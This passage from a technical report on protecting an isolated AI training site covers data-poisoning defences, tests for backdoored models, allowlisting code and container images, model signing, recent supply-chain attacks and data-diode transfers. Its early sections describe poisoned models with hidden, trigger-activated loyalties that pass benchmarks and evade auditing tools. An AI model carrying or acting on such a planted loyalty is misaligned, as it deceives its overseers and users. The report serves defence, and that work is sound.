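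Strict limits are more practical for fine-tuning data because there is much less of it. The dataset that Draganov and colleagues used had 52,000 examples, which one person could read in under six months at a minute each. Reading every example would catch crude poison but might miss theirs, which looked harmless to the researchers, though they did not formally test human reviewers.

The site can keep a provenance record for each document it accepts, giving the document's address, the date of collection and, for machine-generated text, the model that wrote it. Hashes and signatures can show that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded it, but not that its author was honest. The record is most useful after someone discovers an attack, because the site can then find everything else from the same source and every model trained on it. Removing the poison from a model already trained on it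 may mean retraining the model from scratch.

### Freezing the corpus

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages. An attacker can buy an expired address and put new content there. Importing one stored copy of the pages prevents this, and nobody can now add anything to a copy made several years ago.

A frozen copy also gives the defender more time. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects them. The adaptive attacks described above worked because the attacker knew the detector, but a site could hold a snapshot in its staging area for a year and scan it with detectors that didn't exist when the attacker wrote the poison. It could also compare several snapshots of the same page, as Graf and colleagues propose, and treat newly added comments as riskier.

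However, any poison that was on the web when the snapshot was made is still in it, and a state attacker may have planted poison years earlier. The model will also lack information about later events unless the site imports newer text, which brings the problem back for that part of the corpus.

### Testing the trained model

If poisoned content gets through, the remaining way to catch it before the model is used is to examine the model itself. Ordinary capability tests don't reveal it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

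Draganov and colleagues tried tests for hidden loyalties. When they questioned models that always showed the planted preference, a language-model judge flagged a problem in every test, but it also flagged one in 30% of tests on a clean model. The questions worked much less well on models that showed the preference only after a trigger, and an automated auditing tool could barely tell poisoned models from clean ones. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it, and it could be almost any phrase.

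Draganov and colleagues suggest also comparing a model's internal values before and after fine-tuning. This suits a site that fine-tunes a model it already trusts. It is less useful for finding poison in the original corpus, because there is no clean earlier version of the model to compare with.

An isolated site has some protection against a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the attacker must also get the trigger through the guard. But a trigger such as a file path or a common word may already be inside. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, for example by permitting only certain commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones. These controls don't depend on knowing the trigger, and on an isolated site a command to download a program from the internet would fail anyway. They would do little against a model that gives slanted advice or writes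 code with subtle flaws, because neither requires a forbidden command. Such a backdoor could also go unnoticed until the owner releases the model for use outside the site.

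## Allowlisting code: packages, compiled kernels and container images

Message guards mostly refuse imported code, as GCSB's manual requires for classified systems. A training site can't refuse all code, because it imports packages, kernels and container images in order to run them. The usual way to control which programs it admits is an allowlist. Restricted pickle loaders use an allowlist of the functions a checkpoint may call, but a list for packages and images has to cover whole programs.

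### Five ways to write the list

The simplest allowlist permits files by type. It might accept Python packages and refuse Windows installers. This reduces the number of formats the site has to handle, but it does not keep out malicious Python packages.

A list can also name sources, such as PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. A match shows only that PyPI served the file. Anyone can publish there, so the list should also name the project. The site then relies on both the registry and the project's account being secure.

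A stricter list gives the hash of each permitted file. SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. A match therefore shows that the file is identical to the approved one. Kalu and Davis (2025) point out in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that a match doesn't show who published the file. The hash also has to come from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who replaced the file there could have replaced the hash too.

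A signer allowlist identifies publishers by their cryptographic keys. The publisher signs a file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that whoever held the private key signed those exact bytes. One entry covers all of a publisher's future releases, which saves work but also approves files that nobody at the site has seen.

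Finally, a list can name build processes. Build provenance is a record, usually signed, of which service built a file, how, and from what source code. A match between this record and the list shows that the file came from the expected pipeline, but the file will still be malicious if its source code was.

Each of these lists relies on the judgement of either the publisher or the employee who added a hash, and none establishes what a program does.

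Kalu and Davis explain why signatures matter more to an isolated site than to most users. Someone who downloads a package directly from a well-run registry benefits from its login checks, audit logs and encrypted connections. When someone copies the file into an isolated network, those protections are lost, but the signature stays with the file, so the high side can check the signature again.

### A container image from registry to launch

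NVIDIA's 10 GB PyTorch image is a stack of layers. Each one is a tar archive that adds files to the layers beneath it or changes them, and together they form the file system that the program sees. The image's manifest is a short JSON file that lists the layers. A shortened one, with invented values, might look like this:

```
{"schemaVersion": 2,
 "config": {"digest": "sha256:5f3a...", "size": 31874},
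 "layers": [
   {"digest": "sha256:9c1b...", "size": 29727061},
   {"digest": "sha256:e07d...", "size": 4218330112}]}
```

A digest is a hash used as a name. The config file holds settings such as the command to run at launch.

Researchers usually ask for an image by its tag, a readable label such as a version number. The publisher can move a tag to a different image at any time, so the site should approve the manifest's digest instead. The manifest contains the digest of every layer, so approving this one digest specifies the exact contents of all 10 GB. The manifest for an image with 50 layers is under 10 KB.

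In the staging area, the site checks the publisher's signature on the manifest's digest. It needs the right public key to do this, and an attacker might try to supply a different one. LiteLLM, which connects applications to many companies' language models, signs its container images. Its *Security Update* (2026) recommends taking the key from one fixed commit (a recorded version of the source code), because nobody can change a commit without changing its hash. An isolated site should fetch each key once, confirm it through a second channel and keep its own copy.

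The guard then hashes the config file and each layer and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. One processor core can hash very roughly a gigabyte a second, so this takes about ten seconds. The guard rejects the image if a layer is missing or its hash differs, or if the delivery contains a file that the manifest doesn't list.

Next, the guard opens the layers. The strict rules for tar archives of training data don't fit here, because a Linux file system needs links between files. If layer 3 contains an approved library and layer 40 contains another file at the same path, the program will load the one from layer 40. A scanner therefore has to stack the layers as the container software does and examine the result. It should also examine each layer separately, because a file that a later layer hides is still in the image.

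Many container images come with a software bill of materials, a list of their components and versions. The site can check this list against databases of known vulnerabilities. The list is less useful for detecting a deliberate attack, because the tools that generate it often rely on the image's own record of installed packages, and an attacker can overwrite a library file without changing that record. For stronger evidence, the site can hash every file in the assembled image and compare the hashes with those of files in the original packages. Reviewers can then concentrate on the files without a match.

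If the image passes, the site signs the manifest's digest with its own key and sends the image to the high side. The layers have to cross unchanged, because if the guard unpacked and recompressed a layer, the layer's digest would probably change and the image would no longer match its manifest.

The last check happens at launch, when the high side's cluster software blocks any image without the site's signature. This catches images that someone altered after import or brought in by another route. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a similar tool for model files on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers. The tool adds a small container that verifies the model's signature before the main program starts, but only to jobs that carry a certain label. A high-security site should run this check by default.

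An approved image can still change after launch. Its start-up script might install another package from the site's internal copy of PyPI, and the image's digest doesn't cover that package. A site can prevent this by making the container's file system read-only and cutting training machines off from the internal package store.

### Why compiled kernels are hard to inspect

FlashAttention's main library file contains many compiled versions of the same routine, for different chips, number types and sizes, and the CPU code that starts the routine on the accelerator.

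A disassembler can turn machine code back into a list of instructions, but compilation usually removes the comments and most of the names, and it rearranges the programmer's steps for speed. NVIDIA supplies a disassembler for its accelerators but documents the instructions only briefly. A reviewer would have to work out the purpose of millions of instructions, and no automatic tool can determine in general what a program will do.

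The library's processor code runs with the same permissions as the training job, so malicious code there could read the model's weights as soon as Python loads the library. Malicious accelerator code could change the results of a calculation, perhaps only for certain inputs.

Testing finds some of these problems. The site can run the kernel and a slow, simple version of the same routine on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Accelerators may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly, so the test has to tolerate small differences. The test will miss a well-chosen trigger. If the kernel misbehaves only when four particular 16-bit values appear in a certain place, a random input has one chance in 2^64 (about 18 quintillion) of triggering it.

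### Code that doesn't exist until the program runs

A list of approved binaries also misses code that a program compiles while it runs. PyTorch can generate new kernels for a model during training. It typically writes them in Triton, a language for accelerator code, then compiles them for the chip and tensor sizes in use. Some libraries ship kernels in an intermediate form, which NVIDIA's driver finishes compiling on the site's machine. In both cases, the resulting machine code never crosses the guard, and nobody can put its hash on the list in advance.

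Launch controls in the operating system don't solve this. They typically check files that the main processor is about to run. A program passes accelerator code to the driver as data, so such a control doesn't check it.

Python has a simpler form of the same problem, because an approved interpreter will run any script it can read. The list therefore has to cover scripts as well as binaries. For code compiled at run time, the site can approve the compiler and everything that feeds it, including the model code and settings. It can instead run the job once on a separate build machine, save the compiled kernels, add their hashes to the list and turn off compilation for the real run. This second option is stricter, but a change in batch size or sequence length may require a kernel that wasn't saved, and the job would then stop or fall back to slower code.

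### Rebuilding from source

The site can avoid importing most machine code by importing source code and compiling it inside. An attacker then gains nothing from breaking into the publisher's build machine or swapping the finished package. They have to put the malicious code in the source, where reviewers might see it.

Compiling is fairly quick. FlashAttention takes minutes to build on a large server, though it can take hours on a small one, and the site has to repeat the build for each PyTorch version it uses. Review takes much longer. A PyTorch release often contains 3,000 or more changes. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 750 hours, or about 19 weeks for one person, and a new release comes out every two or three months. Two full-time reviewers could roughly keep up with PyTorch, not including its dependencies, but they would still miss some well-disguised flaws.

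If a build is reproducible, meaning the same source and tools always produce identical output, the site can also check a package by compiling it on two build machines and comparing hashes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for supply-chain security, cautions that the machines must be independent. If both run the same vulnerable build software, an attacker can compromise both. The comparison also can't detect malicious source code or dependencies.

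Some software isn't available as source code. NVIDIA keeps the source of several important libraries private, so a site that uses its chips has to accept its binaries and rely on hashes and signatures. The compiler is also an import, and a malicious one could add harmful code to every program it builds, even if reviewers had checked every line of their source code.

### Signatures on models

Checkpoints need signatures too, and a release like Kimi K2.5 has more than 60 files. Under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Model Signing specification, or OMS, the publisher lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). This stops an attacker from combining the weights from one release with the configuration file from another, which would be possible if the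 publisher signed each file separately. The signature is in its own file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

A guard can use this list as the delivery's manifest and refuse any file that isn't on it. Hashing Kimi K2.5's 0.6 terabytes would take about ten minutes on one processor core, and less on several.

Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, or use Sigstore and avoid having to manage one. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, and a public log records the signature. Whoever verifies the model has to specify which account they expect, because an impostor can produce a valid signature with their own account. An isolated site can't query the public log, so the model has to arrive with the log's proof that the signature was recorded, and the site needs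 its own copy of Sigstore's root keys.

Adoption is further along among publishers than among users. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, all NVIDIA-published models in its catalogue have been signed since March 2025. In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (July 2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, says that Kaggle, a platform for sharing models and data, signs each model when someone uploads it and verifies the signature on its own servers. He presents automatic checks in PyTorch and JAX, another training library, only as a future possibility. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* likewise describes enforcement at download as manual. The lack of automatic checks matters less to a site with a guard, because the guard can check every incoming model.

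The next major version should combine a model's signature with other signed claims, such as its test scores or the model it was derived from. One proposed format puts each claim on its own line, and Maruseac notes that somebody could delete a line. A guard would need to know which claims to expect.

A valid signature shows only that the weights are the publisher's. If the publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the signature will still be valid.

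### Build provenance

SLSA has three levels for builds. Level 1 requires a record of the build, called provenance, but anyone could forge it. At Level 2 a hosted build service signs the record, which protects the package from changes after the build. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep its signing keys away from the project's own build steps. According to SLSA, forging provenance at this level is "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries", though state-backed attackers may be able to do it.

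The levels cover one build at a time, so a container image can have Level 3 provenance while some of the packages inside it have none. SLSA also doesn't address producers who write malicious software. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a separate source track that covers how projects write, review and manage code (SLSA, 2025). Tracks for dependencies and the build environment are still in development.

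*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out another gap in provenance records, which show how a package was built but not which registry later distributed it. This matters little to a site that checks the package's bytes, because the check will fail if anyone changed them along the way. By 2026 some widely used projects were publishing Level 3 provenance, and attackers had found a way to obtain it for their own code.

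### Two compromised packages

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. According to the project's provisional account, they bypassed its normal release process and uploaded the files directly. The source code on GitHub was clean. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* stresses that anyone who had reviewed that code was mistaken if they assumed the package matched it.

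The second case is TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. They used TanStack's own release pipeline, and Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the malicious versions carried valid SLSA Level 3 provenance. CybelAngel calls this the first documented case of its kind on npm, the main JavaScript registry. A training site has little use for these packages, but Python projects often release their software through the same kind of pipeline.

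The table shows which allowlists would have stopped each attack.

| The list names | LiteLLM, March 2026 | TanStack, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| File type | No | No |
| Source | No if it named PyPI, yes if it named the GitHub repository | No if it named npm |
| Exact hash | Yes, if the entries predated the attack | Yes, if the entries predated the attack |
| Signer | Only if the signing key was out of the attackers' reach | No, if the pipeline was the approved signer |
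| Build process | Yes, if the project published provenance and the site required it | No |

LiteLLM's own container image is some evidence for the exact approach. It installs fixed versions of its dependencies and didn't use the compromised packages, so its users were unaffected.

A hash list protects a site only until somebody updates it. An employee who added the newest TanStack release on 11 May would have approved the malware, and a provenance check would have given them false confidence. Holding each new version in the site's staging area for two weeks helps, because other users will often discover the problem first. PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM files after about 40 minutes, by the project's count. However, the project asked everyone who had installed LiteLLM over a period of more than five hours to check their systems. Kurmi published his warning about TanStack on the day of the attack.

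*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* attributes the quick discovery of the LiteLLM attack to a bug, without which the attack might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks. Waiting before importing a new release would also do little against malware that activates only at its target site. Waiting delays security fixes too, so the site needs a faster route for urgent ones, with more review to make up for the shorter wait.

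Three weeks after the TanStack attack, attackers compromised at least 32 of Red Hat's npm packages, again with valid provenance. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces this to a compromised employee account, which the attackers used to add commits outside the project's normal history and so bypass code review. A stricter provenance rule might have caught this attack by requiring the source commit to belong to the project's main branch and to have a second person's approval. SLSA's new source track covers this kind of control.

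### Trusting a model hub by name

In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into part of Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials. OpenAI (2026) later connected the incident to an evaluation of its own models. Anyone who had downloaded a model from the site needed to know whether the intruder had altered hosted files.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the company's own container images and published packages as "verified clean". For public models, datasets and Spaces (small hosted applications), it reports "no evidence of tampering". This is a weaker assurance, because it depends on how complete the company's logs were and how thoroughly the company searched them. The company was still investigating whether the intruder had reached customer data. Hosted files were probably not altered, but the evidence for this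 is the company's own statement.

A site that had recorded a model's hashes before July could check for itself by downloading the model again and comparing hashes. Without earlier hashes, it would need the publisher's signature, made with a key that Hugging Face doesn't hold. Kalu and Davis describe a similar problem from 2013, when attackers broke into RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language. Its operators rebuilt the service and verified its packages.

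A model hub is a poor allowlist entry, even if nobody has broken into it. Hugging Face has more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), and a rule that permits the hub permits all of them. In spring 2026 someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter (`openai/privacy-filter`), a model that removes personal information from text, and published it with malware as `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the count.

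The site's allowlist should name the publisher's account and the exact version of the model, with a hash for every file. If the publisher signs its models, the guard should also check the signature. The site then relies on Hugging Face only to deliver the files. If an intruder changes one, its hash won't match the allowlist and the guard will reject the delivery.

### Research code that changes every day

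Researchers change training code many times a day and may object that exact lists are unworkable. If each change has to wait for someone to approve a hash, they will look for ways around the system.

The objection is weaker for outside software, because a research group can usually wait two weeks for a new PyTorch release. Most of the daily changes are in the site's own code, where the site can approve a build process instead of individual hashes. Researchers submit source code, a second person reviews it, and the site's build service compiles and signs the result. The cluster runs anything with that signature, so nobody has to edit a list. SLSA gives the example of a large company that requires two-person review for every production change across hundreds or thousands of teams, and cites Google's internal system as a case study. Review on that scale is evidently possible, although Google's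 engineers mostly aren't running short-lived experiments.

For those experiments, the site can set up a separate research zone with looser rules. Researchers there could run unreviewed code and newly released packages, but only with small models and public data. SLSA similarly sets no requirements for test builds that run on the machine that built them. The production zone, which holds the valuable weights, would accept only reviewed code from the site's build service. Rules such as the SL5 draft's code-signing requirements would matter most there.

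The production zone has to treat the research zone as a low side. Code should cross as source, and the production zone's own build service should rebuild it. Checkpoints should cross in safetensors format, and data should cross with its provenance record. If researchers could copy a container image straight across, the production zone would be no more secure than the research zone.

The arrangement is least convenient for work on the largest models. Some faults appear only when thousands of accelerators run together, so an engineer fixing a stalled training run can't reproduce them on a small model in another zone. The site could let two people approve a change for a single job in these cases, with a log entry and an automatic expiry. An idle cluster is expensive, so there will be pressure to use this exception often. If it becomes routine, unreviewed code will run next to the weights that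 the zones were meant to protect.

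## Protocol breaks and one-way links at bulk volume

An approved import still has to cross the boundary, and the network software that carries it can have flaws. A server processes packet headers, a handshake and encryption settings before it receives any part of a file, and an attacker can target any of these. Message guards protect this software with a protocol break and often add a data diode. Both work the same way for a checkpoint as for a ship's report, but at a training site's volumes, lost packets and slow inspection become serious problems.

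### Ending one connection and starting another

Nexor divides a protocol break between two machines, a "catcher" and a "thrower". Suppose a low-side server sends a corpus file by SFTP, a common file-transfer protocol. The catcher behaves as the destination would. It completes the handshake, decrypts the traffic, acknowledges the packets and assembles the file on its own disk. It then passes the file to the thrower, which opens a new connection to the high-side server and delivers the file.

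The original packets stop at the catcher. *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks*, from the diode maker Owl Cyber Defense, gives the example of Ripple20-style attacks, which hide malicious data in packet headers. Such an attack might take over the catcher, but the malicious headers never reach the high side because the thrower writes its own.

The link between the two machines should use a simpler protocol than the connections on either side. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of ending a TCP connection and resending the data over UDP. Unlike TCP, UDP doesn't wait for replies or resend lost packets. Everfox's appliance uses simple structures inside Ethernet frames. Its FPGA drops the stream if it finds invalid data, and the software on either side logs a problem.

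A protocol break alone does not change the file. A PDF containing an exploit, or a poisoned web page, enters the catcher and leaves the thrower unchanged. Everfox's *High Speed Verifier* (2024) uses the term "data break" for a stricter design that never delivers the data it received. Transformation is based on the same idea.

The break also ends the sender's encryption at the catcher, so the encryption can't protect a bulk transfer from tampering after that point. Because of the break, the sending program also reports success once the catcher has the file, even if the file never reaches the high side.

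### Diodes, firewalls and disks

A protocol break can work in both directions, but Nexor points out that two-way traffic weakens it. The catcher has to pass along parts of the original protocol so that the thrower can recreate them. A data diode prevents two-way traffic.

Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025) describes a small module that has a light receiver but nothing that can emit light, so it can't send a signal back along the fibre. An optical fibre carries the signal from the sending server to the module, which converts it to an electrical signal for the receiving server. The module has no software or firmware to attack. The company claims the highest of seven assurance levels under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, but the claim covers only the direction of flow, not whether data entering the diode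 comes out the other end.

NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* does not count a design as cross-domain if a diode brings in untrusted content and software on the trusted side then makes it safe. The NCSC expects hardware to verify at least the structure of the content first. A training site that sent raw PDFs through a diode and extracted their text inside would not meet this expectation.

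An ordinary firewall filters packets but, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, generally makes no protocol break. A proxy ends one connection and starts another, but it also carries the replies, so an attacker who takes it over has a live connection into the protected network. Waterfall Security's *Cross Domain Solutions eBook* (2025) calls what firewalls and proxies do a "minimal" protocol break. It also describes the common practice of layering firewalls from different vendors in the hope that they won't share the same flaw. Layering makes an attack harder, but every layer still allows two-way traffic.

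Carrying disks by hand can be as fast as sending data over a link. A 20 TB hard disk that writes 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours to fill and another 22 to read. Fifty of these disks, written and read in parallel, could move a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) in about two days plus the journey, compared with nine days over a 10-gigabit link.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre treats removable media as a temporary connection between the two networks. A disk gives attackers less opportunity than a permanent link, but its data often skips the content checks that a cross-domain solution would make. The high side also has to trust the disk's firmware and read its file system, which is more complicated than receiving a stream of simple blocks. Because a disk can carry data both ways, malware could write secrets to it before someone removes it. *Air-Gapped Network*, Dave's master's thesis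 on moving data between isolated and connected networks, also describes manual transfer as prone to errors and open to abuse by insiders. A site could use disks to bring a very large corpus to its low-side staging area and send it through a diode from there.

### Getting every block across without replies

A TCP receiver acknowledges the data that arrives, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. Acknowledgements can't travel back across a diode, so the sender has to make losses recoverable in advance.

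The sender first cuts each file into numbered blocks. Everfox's *High Speed Verifier for Turnkey (HSV-T) Applications* (2025) lists support for packets of up to about 8 kilobytes. At 8,000 bytes per packet, a 2-terabyte checkpoint becomes 250 million packets. If the link loses one packet in 100 million, an average of 2.5 packets will go missing per transfer, and the checkpoint will have only about an 8% chance of arriving intact.

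The simplest remedy is to send everything twice, which doubles the transfer time. If losses are independent, the chance that any packet in the checkpoint loses both copies is about one in 40 million.

An error-correcting code adds much less transfer time. For example, a sender might have three short blocks, 1010, 0110 and 1001. It adds a fourth, 0101, which has a 1 in each position where an odd number of the first three have a 1. If the second block is lost, the receiver applies the same rule to the other three to recover 0110. Reed-Solomon codes extend this idea. The sender could add five extra packets to every 100, which would make the transfer 5% longer and let the receiver rebuild the group from any 100 of the 105.

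Real losses often come in bursts. If the receiving server stalls for a hundredth of a second at 10 gigabits per second, it misses about 1,560 packets in a row, enough to lose entire groups. The sender can guard against this by sending one packet from each of 1,000 groups in turn. Each group then loses at most two packets in the same stall, and its five extra packets can replace them.

The last step is to check each rebuilt file against a signed manifest, which is small enough for the sender to send many times. If a file fails, the sender needs to resend only that file. For a release like Kimi K2.5, each file is about 10 GB and takes about eight seconds to resend at 10 gigabits per second.

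But the sender doesn't know the file failed. Dave proposes restoring acknowledgements at the application level, but any such reply is an export. If the high side could report which of 20,000 files had failed, malware there could choose which files to list and so leak up to 20,000 bits. That is far too few to hold a model's weights but plenty for passwords and encryption keys. To avoid needing a reply, the low side can repeat each delivery on a fixed schedule, and the high side can keep only the files it still lacks. An operator can handle the rare file that keeps failing.

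### Splitting files without weakening the checks

The program that reassembles the blocks reads untrusted data, so it needs its own checks. If a file should contain 250 million blocks and one arrives numbered 4 billion, the program must reject that block. Without this check, it would calculate a position 32 terabytes into the file and try to write there. It should also refuse a delivery in which two blocks have the same number but different contents.

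Splitting a file can also hide an attack, because a scanner that looks at one block at a time will miss a malicious sequence that spans two blocks. The scanner therefore has to examine the complete file, either before the split or after reassembly, which takes a lot of storage for the largest imports. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE CORE* (2024) sets no maximum file size, but the servers on each side of the diode must have enough disk space.

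The site can reduce this problem by dividing data into shards that are each a valid file. Large safetensors releases are already split this way, with a header in every weight file. A corpus of token IDs could be sent as one-gigabyte files, each starting with its own token count. A verifier can check each file independently and pass it on before the next arrives, but it still needs the manifest to tell whether the set is complete.

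The manifest also helps with volume limits. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends monitoring the size and quantity of traffic and acting when it passes a threshold. A threshold suited to ordinary messages would stop a corpus import within seconds, but with no threshold the site would get no warning of excess traffic. The site could instead set each delivery's limit from the total in that delivery's manifest.

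### How long a transfer takes

Network speeds are measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, so calculating transfer time requires multiplying the file size by eight. At four bytes per token, FineWeb is 60 terabytes, or 480 trillion bits. Sending it over a link at 1 gigabit per second takes 480,000 seconds, or about 5.6 days.

Diodes on the market are faster than that. Owl Cyber Defense's *Next-Gen High Speed Data Diode Solutions* (2025) lists models that run at up to 10, 50 and 100 gigabits per second. Patton also offers a 100-gigabit diode. Owl mentions AI training as a use for its fast diodes, but its example is of moving classified research data out to unclassified computers. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* gives a top speed of 10 gigabits per second for the company's product, the same as Arbit's faster model.

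Some guards are nearly as fast as the 10-gigabit diodes. Everfox's *High Speed Guard Datasheet* (2025) reports that a typical installation sustains more than 9 gigabits per second on an ordinary server. Everfox launched a newer version in 2026, which may be faster. Guards that handle separate files tend to be slower. Owl Cyber Defense's *U.S. Cross Domain Solutions* lists a speed of up to 1 gigabit per second for its file-transfer guard. Everfox's *Share Sensitive Intelligence Rapidly* gives typical rates of 23 to 50 GB an hour for an automated drop box, where users leave files for checking and transfer.

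| Speed | Example | 2 TB checkpoint | 60 TB corpus | 1 petabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–50 GB an hour | Everfox's drop box | 40–87 hours | 50–109 days | 2.3–5 years |
| 1 gigabit per second | Owl Cyber Defense's file-transfer guard | 4.4 hours | 5.6 days | 93 days |
| 10 gigabits per second | Diodes from Arbit Cyber Defence Systems and OPSWAT | 27 minutes | 13 hours | 9.3 days |
| 100 gigabits per second | Owl Cyber Defense's fastest diode | 2.7 minutes | 80 minutes | 22 hours |

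These times assume that each link always runs at the full speed its vendor states. Packet headers, error correction and slow disks all add to the transfer time. Even if a transfer took twice as long, a 10-gigabit diode could import the corpus in little more than a day. The link is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck for a site that imports a large corpus every few months.

### When inspection is slower than the link

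The drop box is at least 80 times slower than the same company's guard, which the company rates at 9 gigabits per second. Everfox reports a similar gap for another product, Data Guard, which can sustain 8.5 gigabits per second over TCP but moves files at only "200Gb/hr". At that rate, the corpus would take 100 days if the unit is gigabits, or 12.5 days if it is gigabytes. Everfox doesn't explain why file transfer is slower, but receiving, checking and recording separate files probably accounts for much of the difference.

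The number of files can matter as much as their size. In *NATO Naval Force Achieves NCSC-Certified Cross Domain File Security*, Predoiu describes an OPSWAT system that is "scalable to processing over one million files per day". This is the vendor's stated capacity, and it doesn't show that the unnamed navy has ever moved that many. Imports to the secret network pass through several antivirus engines and content disarm, and suspicious files also go to a sandbox, which emulates running them to see what they do.

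Inspecting a billion documents separately would take 1,000 days at a million files a day. If each were a web page with 3 kilobytes of text, the whole set would be only 3 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link could carry in 40 minutes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the naval system also handles firmware, software patches and containerized applications, which need far more complex checks than a page of plain text. Still, it illustrates what would happen if a site sent every web page through a guard as a separate file of unknown type.

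Large individual files pose a different problem because they can be hard to inspect even when they transfer quickly. A 10 GB container image crosses a 10-gigabit link in eight seconds, but OPSWAT lists container archives among the objects that are difficult or impossible to inspect with ordinary security tools because of their size, structure or opacity. It describes a separate, tightly controlled environment where staff can examine such files without endangering the main network. A faster link does little to shorten that examination.

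Guard designers have some experience with large imports. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) lists "Extremely Large File Transfer" among the applications that its X-ARBITOR guard supports. The guard also handles structured messages and complex files such as PDFs. A training site imports both very large files and very large numbers of small documents, so it needs to know how fast a guard processes each.

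### Batches and parallel guards

Packing 50,000 web pages into each file reduces a billion pages to 20,000 files. The guard still has to read all of each file, which is now about 150 megabytes, so the half hour calculated from a rate of a million files a day isn't a reliable estimate.

Batching reduces the work repeated for every file, such as starting a scanner and writing a log entry. It doesn't weaken a check that reads every value, such as a range check on token numbers, but it can weaken others. An antivirus program may skip files above a certain size or stop partway through. A sandbox may open the container without opening the documents inside. The site has to test its tools on full-sized batches, with known bad documents placed near the end.

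Rejecting a whole batch also discards the good documents in it. Suppose one document in 10,000 fails a check. A batch of 50,000 will contain five failures on average, and more than 99% of batches will have at least one. If the guard rejects whole batches, the site will lose nearly its entire corpus, and its staff will soon want to relax the check. A better rule is to reject the whole batch only if its container is malformed, and otherwise to drop just the documents that fail. The guard then writes the remaining documents to a new batch and records which ones it left out.

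Parallel checking doesn't have these problems, because each document can get the same treatment as before. A hundred copies of the naval system would process a billion documents in 10 days, if each one really could handle a million files a day. Everfox's verifier checks several streams at once, and customers can add more units for higher throughput. AI developers are also used to running many processors. If a check takes one second per document, 10,000 processor cores can check a billion documents in about 28 hours.

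Some checks compare documents with each other, and dividing the work among machines can weaken them. Suppose an attacker plants 250 similar pages. If the site spreads its corpus at random over 100 machines, each machine will receive only about two or three of those pages, which may be too few to reveal a pattern. The site can send all documents from one source to the same machine, but an attacker who uses many sources will evade this grouping. The site therefore needs a second stage that compares short summaries of the documents across the whole corpus.

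More guards also mean more opportunities for error. If one of the 100 has an outdated configuration, about 1% of the documents will bypass the new rule. An attacker could submit the same malicious file many times until it reaches that machine. The site should install every guard from the same signed configuration and record the hash of any rejected file so that another guard can't accept it.

A site can run the slow checks before data reaches the link. It can scan, convert and compare documents in its low-side staging area for weeks, then send the result across in a simple format that hardware can check at full speed. Everfox says its verifier does this with byte streams. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) supports this division of work, since it treats cross-domain security as an approach to whole data flows and not as a single appliance. However, the staging machines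 handle untrusted files, so the last verifier must repeat any check the high side depends on.

Urgent imports shouldn't wait behind a 13-hour corpus transfer. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' diode has 64 data channels and lets operators prioritize some of them. A site could reserve one channel for security patches and still send each patch through its own checks.

### Live requests and local mirrors

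Some training work depends on sending requests and receiving responses. For example, installation software queries a registry to find which versions of a package exist, and a model learning to do research may search the web thousands of times during a training run. With a one-way link for imports, these requests can't leave the site.

Opening a small return path just for requests would be risky because the requests can carry stolen data. A package name of 50 characters, each from a set of 32, holds 250 bits, so two lookups are enough to steal a 256-bit encryption key. A limit on requests could prevent the theft of a 2-terabyte checkpoint, which would take 64 billion lookups, but it wouldn't prevent the theft of the key. GCSB makes a related point in favour of diodes, which is that separate paths for incoming and outgoing data make it hard for an attacker to use one route both to launch an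 attack and to get information out.

A local mirror answers many of these requests inside the site. For packages, a low-side machine downloads the approved versions and their dependencies, and the site checks them against its allowlist. The files cross the diode to a server that responds to installation software as the public registry would. Researchers can use their normal commands, and nobody outside learns which packages they install.

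Similar arrangements already exist for other data. OPSWAT's diode can carry antivirus updates and Windows patches and copy folders from one side to the other. The NCSC recommends copying an industrial plant's operating records through a one-way link to a second database, which office systems can query without contacting the plant. A package mirror also lets users query a copy, but the data moves into the protected network instead of out of it.

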